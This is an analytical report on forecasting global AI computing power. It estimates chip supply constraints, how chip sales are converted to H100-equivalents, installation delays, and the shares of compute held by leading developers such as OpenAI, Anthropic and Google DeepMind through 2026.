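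Finally, AI chips share packaging lines with other processors. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's general-purpose processors, which AI agents need in large numbers, to take a larger share of CoWoS capacity in 2027. But outside packaging companies could add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, according to an estimate relayed by TrendForce (2026), and a forecast based only on TSMC's own lines would miss that capacity.

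### The scarcest input in late 2026

All three inputs were short in the third quarter of 2026. Chen (2026) reported shortages of TSMC's packaging and of its two most advanced logic processes in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that in July Wei had described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight".

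Packaging is nevertheless the constraint most likely to ease soon. The investors quoted by TrendForce in June expected the gap between CoWoS demand and supply to narrow from about 20% to about 10% by the end of 2026. TrendForce itself was more cautious. According to I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*, it expected the severe shortage to start to ease slightly by 2027, helped by customers taking orders to other packagers.

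Memory makers describe a much longer shortage. SK hynix said in October that its HBM and ordinary memory were effectively sold out through 2029 and that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply. It expects the shortage to last through 2030. Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027 and expects supply to stay tight in 2028 (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상*). One reason Samsung gave is that the next generations of HBM use larger dies, so each wafer yields fewer.

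These companies profit when buyers fear a shortage, and buyers who fear one may ask for more than they need. The requests for twice the supply are therefore weak evidence of the size of the gap. The move to 8-layer stacks is better evidence of a shortage, because customers would be unlikely to accept less memory per stack if they could get taller ones.

HBM supply is still growing. 권 and 박 (2026) report in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* that SK hynix's newest plant will reach full capacity by the end of 2026 and that yields of HBM4, the latest generation, have beaten the company's plan. We can't infer how many gigabytes a company will ship from the fact that its memory is sold out.

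The outlook for logic wafers has changed the most since Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, which did not expect them to limit AI chip production in the near term. In January 2026, TSMC's management called its wafer supply the main bottleneck for AI, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but it is now building more 3-nanometer plants. One in Taiwan should start production in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter, and others in Taiwan and Japan in 2028. Google's and AMD's newest chips used 3-nanometer dies in 2025, so AI chip designers now compete with phone makers for the same wafers.

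Memory has probably replaced packaging as the scarcest input, with 3-nanometer wafers close behind. Epoch AI's component estimates end with 2025, so the evidence for 2026 is mainly statements from suppliers and analysts. A forecast for 2027 should calculate the limits from packaging, memory and wafers. A forecast based only on CoWoS growth would assume that memory output also rises by two-thirds in a year, or by more if each chip carries more memory.

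### How earlier capacity forecasts turned out

Most published forecasts of CoWoS capacity have been too low. Bajarin's review cites an August 2023 forecast that capacity would be 25,000 to 30,000 wafers a month in 2025 and that packaging was very unlikely to remain a bottleneck after 2024. The review compares this with a figure of more than 80,000, which was itself a forecast from January 2025. The equipment makers' figure is 70,000, so the 2023 forecast was too low by a factor of 2.3 to 2.8 and the January 2025 forecast was slightly too high.

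For the end of 2026 there are four earlier forecasts to compare with the current estimate of 130,000:

- In August 2024, Epoch AI cited TSMC's plan to expand by 60% a year through 2026. Starting from the 33,000 to 35,000 wafers a month then expected for the end of 2024, that comes to about 87,000.
- TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) relayed a newspaper forecast of 90,000.
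- Nenni's series had 90,000 to 110,000.
- In June 2025, DIGITIMES projected 88,000 because it expected growth in Nvidia's high-end shipments to slow.

| Forecast | Date made | Target date | Forecast wafers per month | Later figure | Later figure ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry forecast in Bajarin | Aug 2023 | 2025 | 25,000–30,000 | 70,000 | 2.3–2.8 |
| TSMC plan cited by Epoch AI | Aug 2024 | End of 2026 | 87,000 | 130,000 | 1.5 |
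| Newspaper forecast in TrendForce | Dec 2024 | End of 2026 | 90,000 | 130,000 | 1.4 |
| Nenni | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 70,000 | 0.9–1.1 |
| Nenni | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | 130,000 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Industry forecast in Bajarin | Jan 2025 | End of 2025 | over 80,000 | 70,000 | under 0.9 |
| DIGITIMES | June 2025 | End of 2026 | 88,000 | 130,000 | 1.5 |

The 130,000 figure is an estimate, since TSMC doesn't publish one. The investors quoted by TrendForce gave a range of 120,000 to 140,000, and the four forecasts for the end of 2026 would be too low on average at either end of that range.

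Raising every new forecast by 40% to correct for this would be a mistake, because the misses all come from one boom, in which TSMC repeatedly expanded faster than it had planned, and today's forecasts already assume rapid expansion. According to TrendForce, TSMC projected in May 2026 that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year between 2022 and 2027, compared with 60% in the 2024 plan.

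The track record of memory forecasts is harder to use. A 2024 forecast put total revenue from the two main types of memory chip at about $206 billion in 2025 and $214 billion in 2026. Bajarin's current estimates are about 14% higher for 2025 and 2.6 times as high for 2026. Much of the 2026 gap must reflect prices, so it is little guide to how many AI chips the memory could go into. For HBM alone, Epoch AI's 2024 analysis cited an analyst forecast that production volume would grow by 45% a year from 2023 to 2028. The HBM market's value nearly doubled in 2025, but we can't tell how far off that forecast was without volume figures.

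### The error one year and three years ahead

CoWoS equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive after TSMC orders it (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). Orders already placed therefore largely determine capacity for the next few quarters, which gives forecasts for the coming year some firm basis. In the table, forecasts made 11 to 18 months ahead range from slightly too high to too low by a factor of 1.5, which corresponds to an interval ratio of about 1.7 for packaging capacity.

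Converting capacity to chips adds error, because packages per wafer, memory per chip and the share of packaging that goes to other processors are all uncertain. A ratio of 1.4 is a reasonable guess for all three together. If this error is unrelated to the error in capacity, the combined ratio is about 1.9. An interval ratio of 2 is therefore suitable for the computing power of the chips produced one year ahead.

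At three years, the ratio of the high estimate to the low one depends on whether errors persist. It would grow from 2 at one year to about 3.3 if each year's error were independent, or to 8 if the same error recurred every year. Past forecasts have mostly missed in the same direction, which suggests a ratio toward the upper end. Three years is also long enough for the limiting input to change, as it did between 2024 and 2026. Epoch AI's 2024 range of 30% to 100% growth a year gives a ratio of only 3.6 over three years, but it covers the growth in dies and not the error in converting them into computing power. A ratio of about 6 is more realistic because it allows for an error of roughly a factor of 2.5 in either direction, about the size of the miss in the August 2023 forecast.

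## From chips sold to computing power in operation

Component capacity shows how many AI chips factories could make. Forecasters use sales data to find out how many chips customers received. Chip companies publish their revenue but rarely their unit counts, so Epoch AI's chip sales database infers unit counts from revenue.

### Estimating Nvidia's sales from its revenue

For each type of chip in each quarter, the calculation is:

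**chips sold = revenue from AI chips × that type's share of the revenue ÷ its average price**

Nvidia reports revenue from computing products separately from revenue from networking equipment. Computing products brought in $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of computing revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. It gets each chip's share of revenue mostly from Nvidia's comments to investors, and chip prices from press reports and analysts.

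Blackwell's first quarter of large sales is a simple example. Nvidia had $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2025, and Epoch AI puts the price at $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU:

**$11 billion ÷ $33,000 to $42,000 ≈ 260,000 to 330,000 GPUs**

About 70% of that quarter fell in 2024, so roughly 210,000 of these GPUs belong to the last calendar quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's database lists 201,000 for the same three months.

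The price per GPU is hard to estimate because Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers. Estimates for a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU. Epoch AI uses a lower price range because part of that money pays for networking equipment, which Nvidia reports separately, and because other companies assemble many of the servers.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed shipment figures that provide a check on Epoch AI's model. Through October 2025, he said, the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells, excluding sales to China. The model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The two errors partly cancel, leaving the model's total about 7% too low in H100e. Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs because Nvidia counted the two dies in each chip separately,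 so reading that figure as a number of chips would double the Blackwell count.

Epoch AI's 90% intervals for Blackwell look too narrow. Adding up the top of the interval for every Blackwell chip in every quarter gives 2.97 million, still short of 3 million. To explain the shortfall, Epoch AI suggests that its prices may be slightly too high, that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper, or that cheaper versions of Blackwell made up more of the sales than it assumed.

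Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper. At $25,000 each, that would be 5 million GPUs, a quarter more than Huang reported. Epoch AI gets much closer to his number by using prices nearer $30,000, which allow for revenue from server parts.

### Chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves

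Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which turns Google's design into a physical chip and orders production from TSMC. Broadcom publishes its total revenue from AI chips and has said that about 65% to 70% of it comes from custom processors and the rest from networking chips. Epoch AI then estimates how much of the custom-chip revenue comes from Google.

Google's price per chip is not public either, so Epoch AI estimates the production cost and adds Broadcom's profit. A TPUv7, the newest version in its data, costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make. Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs may be around 60%, so Google would pay about 2.5 times the production cost, or roughly $12,000. Epoch AI considers margins from 50% to 65% plausible. Across that range, the price varies from 2 to 2.9 times the production cost, so uncertainty about the margin alone produces an interval ratio of 1.4.

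Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). If 65% to 70% of that came from custom processors and Google accounted for 78% of those, as the bank HSBC forecast for 2026, Google would have bought 710,000 to 760,000 TPUs at $12,000 each. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that about 800,000 TPUs shipped in the third quarter, 65% more than in the quarter before. Their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100e because the mix shifted toward more powerful chips.

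The mix matters for revenue too, because computing power per dollar varies widely between chips. The table uses the prices and ratings in Epoch AI's quarterly data from January 2026. The H20 is a slower Hopper chip that Nvidia made for China under US export controls.

| Chip | Price | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | $12,000 | 0.15 | $80,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | $12,000 | 0.32 | $38,000 |
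| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.5 | $17,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.5 | $15,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |
| Google TPUv7 | $11,700 | 2.3 | $5,000 |
| Google TPUv6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |

Google and Amazon pay less for chips they design themselves because the price doesn't include Nvidia's profit margin. Dividing Google's spending on TPUs by the price of an H100 would underestimate the company's computing power by a factor of five or more.

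Amazon's Trainium chips can't be counted from revenue, because Amazon rents them out through its cloud business and publishes no sales figures for them. Epoch AI based its first estimate largely on satellite images of the data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic, plus rough guesses of those sites' share of all Trainium2 chips. It estimated 2.5 million chips by the end of 2025, and noted in its January data that it was relatively confident the total was above 2 million. In February 2026, Amazon said it had "landed" just over 1.4 million, so the estimate was too high by a factor of 1.8. The error changed the world total by only about 4%, because Trainium2 is a small part of it.

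Epoch AI uses a revenue model for AMD like the one for Nvidia. For the Chinese company Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates, which differ widely. It estimates about 800,000 Huawei chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department had estimated 200,000. The chips that Epoch AI doesn't track probably add less than 10% to the world's AI computing power.

The width of the published intervals varies with how much each company discloses. For the third quarter of 2025, the interval for the B300 runs from 461,000 to 638,000 chips, a ratio of 1.4 between the upper and lower bounds. The ratio is 1.6 for Google's TPUv6e and 3.3 for the TPUv7, which had just entered production. For AMD's MI325X, it is 4.4. The January data has no interval for Trainium2.

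Nvidia supplies over 60% of the total and has some of the narrowest intervals, so the world total is more certain than most of its parts. A ratio of about 1.5 seems reasonable for all the H100e sold to date. This is slightly wider than Nvidia's intervals, to allow for the Blackwell miss and the untracked chips.

### What the H100e leaves out

An H100e measures rated arithmetic speed and ignores memory, the bandwidth between memory and processor, and software. Epoch AI's data counts an H200 as exactly one H100e, although it has 141 GB of memory to the H100's 80 GB. The B200 and B300 also get the same rating, despite a difference of about 100 GB. (Using another number format rarely changes the ratios between chips.)

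For a training run measured in FLOP, these omissions do limited harm, because the time a chip spends waiting on its memory lowers its utilization. But the forecaster needs a utilization figure that suits the chip, since a value measured on H100s may be wrong for a newer chip with a different balance of memory and arithmetic.

The unit is a much worse measure of how many customers a set of chips can serve. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares growth in rated 8-bit computing power with growth in the capacity to run AI agents. Rated power grew 2.6-fold over the year and agent capacity grew 4.6-fold, so using rated power to track agent capacity would have underestimated the growth by a factor of 1.8. Epoch AI built an index of inference performance for this reason, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

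The gap between individual chips can be far larger. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives 57.5 simultaneous agents per GPU for Nvidia's GB300 system, which uses B300s, and 1.4 for the H200. The B300 figure is 41 times the H200's, while its rated speed is 2.5 times as high. The benchmark, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, replays real coding-agent sessions to find the most agents a system can run while meeting speed targets. The ratio depends heavily on those targets, and it does not mean that a B300 trains a model 41 times as fast.

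These gains can still affect the size of a training run indirectly. If a developer can use newer chips to serve the same customers with fewer H100e, it can move the rest to training. That would change the run fraction but not the stock in H100e.

### The delay between sale and operation

Nvidia records revenue when it delivers the hardware, often to a company that builds servers. The server maker still has to assemble and ship the machines, and the data center has to install them. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months. By late 2025, that had fallen to weeks.

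Because the world's stock of chips was growing so quickly, even delays of this length left a large share of them idle. The figure of 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, out of 20 million sold, assumes a delay of one quarter. If the delay was two quarters, only about 12 million were running. Epoch AI now assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters, with one quarter as the middle estimate. This implies that Meta had 68% of its chips in operation at the end of 2024, with a 90% interval from 47% to 84%.

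A problem with one product or with the power supply can keep chips out of operation across the industry. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many Blackwell installations by months, even after the servers had arrived. Chips can also sit unused if a data center or its power connection is late. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

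Strong chip sales are some evidence that such delays were not severe in the recent past, since customers would eventually stop buying chips they couldn't install. But they may keep buying for a while to secure their place in the queue, so this evidence is weakest for the latest quarters, which contribute the most to the stock of chips.

Using one typical delay for every chip also introduces an error. Epoch AI gives the extreme example of an industry in which two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest start work almost at once. If cumulative sales tripled over that year to 20 million H100e, about 11 million would be in operation. These would be the third of all chips that started work at once, plus the other two-thirds of the 6.7 million sold by the start of the year, which would have since left storage. Applying a one-year delay to every chip would give an estimate of only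 6.7 million, because it leaves out the chips sold and installed during the year. When sales are growing, chips that are installed quickly make up most of the working stock.

### Unsold and retired chips

Epoch AI's sales estimates exclude undelivered inventory, so they need no correction for Nvidia's unsold chips. A forecast based on production has to subtract those chips. Because the H20 is so slow, Nvidia's unsold H200s and H20s at the end of 2025 amounted to only about 800,000 H100e, or 4% of cumulative sales.

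Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that have gone out of service, either. It estimates that chips typically last three to six years. In its quarterly data, all the Nvidia and Google chips sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to 1.6 million H100e, so removing all of them would lower the end-2025 total by only 8%.

Chip retirement will matter more if growth slows. If the stock of chips has long tripled every year, about 1% of it is more than four years old, but at growth of 1.5-fold a year that share is 20%. A forecast for 2030 that assumes slower growth should therefore subtract these older chips.

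### How a wrong date changes the answer

When the stock triples every year, a six-month timing mistake changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.7, the square root of three. This mistake is easy to make, and its effect is larger than the error in most of the sales estimates.

One possible error is to treat a total's publication date as the date of its data. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a total that Epoch AI published on January 8, 2026, but the Nvidia and Broadcom figures behind it ended in late October and early November 2025. Sales had reached about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of December, so using 15 million for January would understate the total by a quarter.

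Fiscal years can also cause dating errors. Nvidia's fiscal 2026 ended in January 2026, so nearly all of it fell in calendar 2025. Treating it as calendar 2026 would misdate the sales by 11 months, an error of a factor of 2.7 if growth is threefold a year. A forecaster should note whether a figure covers chips made, sold or running, and on what date, before comparing it with other figures.

### The global stock in 2026

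Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when demand for the H100 took off after the release of ChatGPT. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1) covered the period from 2022 and so included the 2023 surge. Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI finds that the evidence for this is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

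Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100e, the difference between the 20 million sold by December and the 16 million sold by September. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, each quarter's sales are about 26% higher than the last. The 2026 rows are projections from the end-2025 total on that basis, in millions of H100e.

| End of | Sold in the quarter | Sold in total | Running, one-quarter delay | Running, two-quarter delay |
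|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 4 | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| March 2026 | 5 | 25 | 20 | 16 |
| June 2026 | 6 | 31 | 25 | 20 |
| September 2026 | 8 | 39 | 31 | 25 |
| December 2026 | 10 | 49 | 39 | 31 |

About 39 million H100e should therefore be in operation at the end of 2026, nearly two and a half times as many as a year earlier. The projection is not very sensitive to how fast sales grow. The total sold by December would be 45 million if quarterly sales only doubled over the year, and 53 million if they tripled.

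Other 2026 figures are roughly consistent with the table. The 2 million H100e of TPUs would be about 25% of all third-quarter sales, which is plausible given Nvidia's share of over 60%. If Li's 2.6-fold growth in rated computing power applies to the year ending in September 2026, total sales to date would have grown from 16 million H100e in September 2025 to 42 million, close to the 39 million in the table.

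Uncertainty about the delay adds to the error in sales. At the 2026 growth rate, a delay of half a quarter leaves about 1.4 times as much computing power in operation as a delay of two quarters. If the errors are independent, combining this ratio with the ratio of 1.5 for sales, and allowing for the uncertain growth rate, gives a range whose top is about 1.7 times its bottom. For the end of 2026, that range is roughly 30 million to 51 million H100e in operation. This assumes that the forecaster has the right date. Even at the slower growth of 2026, a six-month mistake would change the estimate by a factor of 1.6, enough to put it outside the range.

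## The share one developer can use

The developer share counts the chips a developer uses rather than those it owns. A developer can train on chips it doesn't own, and a company that owns chips may use them for something other than training.

### Owning chips and using them

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the hardware they use, mostly from cloud companies, so a forecast based only on ownership would greatly underestimate the computing power available to them. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had signed $321.4 billion of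 leases that had not yet started.

The same approach gives far too high a figure for a laboratory inside a large company. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, but around half of its AI computing power serves its cloud business, and some of the rest runs advertising, search and other products. Treating all of Google's chips as DeepMind's would overestimate the laboratory's computing power about threefold. Meta likewise uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram.

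Cloud companies also use their own chips to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for customers. Epoch AI includes this computing power in Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for it, and it made up roughly 10% of that total in 2025. Epoch AI leaves it out of OpenAI's total, because Microsoft has paid for it. Counting it would raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%, but a training forecast is better without it, since OpenAI can't move those chips to training.

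### From OpenAI's gigawatts to its chips

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its computing capacity over several years. Its capacity, reported in electrical power, roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 GW in December 2023 to 0.6 GW in December 2024 and 1.9 GW by December 2025. Epoch AI converts these power figures to H100e in three steps.

The 1.9 GW figure most likely covers only the computing equipment, but Epoch AI allows a 10% chance that it covers the whole building, including cooling. In that case, the power available to the equipment would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. After accounting for this possibility, rounding and other small errors, Epoch AI estimates a median of 1.95 GW for the equipment, with a 90% interval from 1.44 to 2.29 GW.

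The second step is to estimate which chips use that power. OpenAI used mostly Nvidia chips and rents them on multi-year contracts, so old chips stay in its fleet as new ones arrive. Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions have the same mix of chip types as Nvidia's sales, adjusted for the delay between sale and operation.

The last step is to divide the power by what each type of chip draws. Including its share of the server and networking equipment, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts and a Blackwell GPU about 2,090 watts. But the Blackwell GPU does 2.5 times as much arithmetic, so a megawatt supports about 690 H100e with H100s or 1,210 H100e with Blackwells. The table shows how much the newer chips raised OpenAI's computing power per megawatt.

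| End of | Disclosed power | Estimated computing power | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | 520 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | 640 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 H100e | 920 |

OpenAI's electrical power grew 9.5-fold in two years, while its computing power grew 17-fold. Scaling up the 2023 computing figure in proportion to electrical power would have given just under 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, which is more than 40% too low.

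Epoch AI checks its power-based estimates of OpenAI's compute against the company's cloud spending, which was reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It estimates the rate of spending at each year's end and divides it by the hourly price of an H100e. This gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025 (interval 1.14 million to 2.41 million), 6% below the power estimate, and 506,000 for the end of 2024, about 30% above it. Epoch AI relies on the power figures because the spending method needs more guesses, including how fast spending grew within each year.

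The spending data also help clarify what the 1.9 GW figure covers. If it covered whole buildings, OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100e, which is below the bottom of the interval estimated from spending.

### The five largest developers

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025. The last column divides each median by the 16 million H100e then in operation.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Interval ratio | Share of stock |
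|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.75 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 1.3 | 4% |

The simulations behind these intervals involve some guesswork, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), so the intervals partly reflect judgment.

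SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX) has the narrowest interval because Epoch AI could almost count its chips. Its Colossus 1 data center near Memphis held 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, equal to 276,000 H100e. The first phase of Colossus 2 nearby added 110,000 Blackwells, or 278,000 H100e. The main uncertainties are the 30,000 to 120,000 H100e at other sites, mostly rented, and whether part of Colossus 2's second phase was already running. A newer version of the model gives 635,000 H100e, with an interval almost as narrow.

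Google publishes no such count for DeepMind, so Epoch AI starts with all the chips Google owns and estimates how many reach the laboratory:

**5.0 million H100e × 69% running × (50% in cloud × 35% + 50% internal × 57%) ≈ 1.6 million H100e**

DeepMind uses an estimated 35% of Google's cloud computing and 57% of its internal computing, including the chips that serve its Gemini model to customers. Together, these shares amount to an estimated 46% of Google's running chips, with an interval from 32% to 67%. The upper end of that interval is 2.1 times the lower end, compared with 1.4 times for the number of chips Google owns and 1.6 times for the fraction running.

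The outside evidence on Google's split is inconsistent. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's computing power. If the cloud business uses half, only 10% is left for running Gemini for consumers and all of Google's other internal work. Meta's interval is wide for the same reason. Its laboratory could have had anywhere from 33% to 81% of the company's running chips.

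Epoch AI's Anthropic estimate depends mainly on a figure from a competitor. taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes an April 2026 memo in which OpenAI put Anthropic at 1.4 GW in 2025. OpenAI was telling investors it was ahead, so it had a motive to choose a low number. But 华尔街见闻's *报道：Anthropic计划年底拥有约5吉瓦可用算力，明年再翻番*, which relays a New York Times report, gives a similar figure of about 1.5 GW.

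Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 suggests that it had less than 1.4 GW. The bill was only 42% of OpenAI's, while 1.4 GW is 74% of OpenAI's power. But Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it pays less for computing because it uses many Amazon and Google chips.

### The leader's share of the operating stock

If chips take one quarter to install, 16 million H100e were in operation, and OpenAI's 1.74 million were 11% of the total. If they take two quarters, only 12 million were in operation, and OpenAI's share rises to 14.5%. These two cases give Epoch AI's range of about 10% to 15%. If installation takes half a quarter, the share would be just under 10%.

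A longer delay raises OpenAI's share because it shrinks the stock while hardly affecting the estimate of OpenAI's chips, which is based on power already in use. DeepMind's share barely changes because a longer delay also lowers the estimate of Google's running chips.

OpenAI may not have been the leader, because its interval overlaps considerably with DeepMind's. If the five estimates are independent, the largest of the five true values has a median of about 1.9 million H100e, or 12% of the stock. The leader's share was therefore probably slightly higher than OpenAI's estimated share.

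Uncertainty in OpenAI's chips and in total sales adds to the error from the delay, widening the range for OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 to about 7–16%, an interval ratio of 2.2.

### Projecting the share forward

The share grows when a developer adds computing power faster than the world does:

**future share = present share × (developer's yearly growth ÷ stock's yearly growth)^years**

OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. Its share therefore rose by half, from about 7% to 11%.

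Epoch AI illustrates the effect with two leading firms, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that together start with 20% of the stock. If they quadruple their computing power every year while the stock triples, their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five:

| Years from start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined share | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |

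At that pace the two firms would have every AI chip in the world after 5.6 years. That estimate is very sensitive to the growth rates. If the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would have all of it in 3.4 years, but if their growth slowed to 3.5-fold while the stock still tripled, it would take more than ten years. The limit would also come sooner if more large developers grew this fast. The five in the earlier table had 38% of the stock, so if their holdings all quadrupled every year, they would have all of it in about three and a half years.

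After that, a developer could grow faster than the stock only by taking chips from a rival. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centers every year, even after allowing for better chips. That spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, close to 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI therefore expects the leading developers' growth to slow within a few years unless AI itself greatly speeds up economic growth.

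The practical ceiling for one developer is well below 100%. If two equal firms had 80% of the stock between them, each would have 40%, which is the top of the range in Epoch AI's 2024 forecast. The forecast's best guess was 33%. Starting from 11% at the end of 2025, OpenAI would reach 33% in late 2029 if its share kept growing by a third each year. Using 33% in a forecast for 2030 therefore means assuming that the leader outgrows the industry for nearly four years.

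### Why the share may stall

Cloud companies have promised many of their chips to other customers under long contracts. Anthropic and OpenAI can still buy those customers out, but doing so is expensive. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the two companies' demand was the most likely cause.

Some compute suppliers also compete with the developers they supply. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock market listing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Google, for example, has to divide its chips between DeepMind and customers that include Anthropic. Anthropic has begun leasing dedicated data centers from other partners, partly to depend less on these companies.

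A developer may run short of money before it runs short of chips. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reviews the version of the prospectus that Anthropic filed on November 2. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. Its computing costs were 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter.

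Anthropic has about $895 billion of commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. About $214 billion of that is cancellable or depends on conditions, such as whether the supplier can raise money or find a site. Counting every signed contract as future capacity would probably overestimate the company's share.

Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion of these commitments in the year after September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company planned to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, which would not quite cover that year's payments. The rest would have to come from revenue or borrowing.

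Other uses of AI chips could keep growing too. Meta and Google earn a lot from recommendation systems, and demand for models that anyone can download and run may be rising quickly. In both cases the extra chips would go to someone other than the leading developer.

### Colossus 1 changes hands

A developer's share can also change much faster than anyone can build a data center. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The site had more than 220,000 GPUs, or about 280,000 H100e, which SpaceXAI had been using to train and run its own model, Grok.

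SpaceX had reportedly struggled to use Colossus 1 with its other data centers. Bloomberg reported mismatched chips and slow connections between the sites, according to Constantin (2026), *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*.

The 280,000 H100e was about 1% of the world's stock in operation in mid-2026, but almost a quarter of what Anthropic had used at the end of 2025. SpaceX's two Colossus sites held about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, which left its own laboratory, SpaceXAI, with at most 1.1 million. Crediting SpaceXAI with everything SpaceX owned would have overestimated its compute by at least a quarter and missed Anthropic's gain.

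The deal has since grown. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. In June, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs across both Colossus sites. As of October, it was to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December.

The October figure doesn't include a chip count, but a similar deal allows a rough estimate. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, probably Blackwells, which would be about 280,000 H100e. At the same price per H100e, Anthropic's $3.1 billion would rent around 940,000, or 2.4% of the stock projected for the end of 2026.

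Anthropic could lose these chips as quickly as it got them. Either side can give 90 days' notice to end the rental, starting in January 2027 for one agreement and in March for the other, so the first chips could go back to SpaceX in April. A forecast of Anthropic's share for mid-2027 has to assume either that the rental continues or that new data centers replace the rented chips in time.

### Capacity at the end of 2026

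Several figures published in 2026 give Anthropic's expected capacity, and they disagree even about the end of the same year:

| Origin of the figure | Date | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's memo to investors | April | 3–4 GW | 7–8 GW |
| Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI | May | 5–6 GW | not given |
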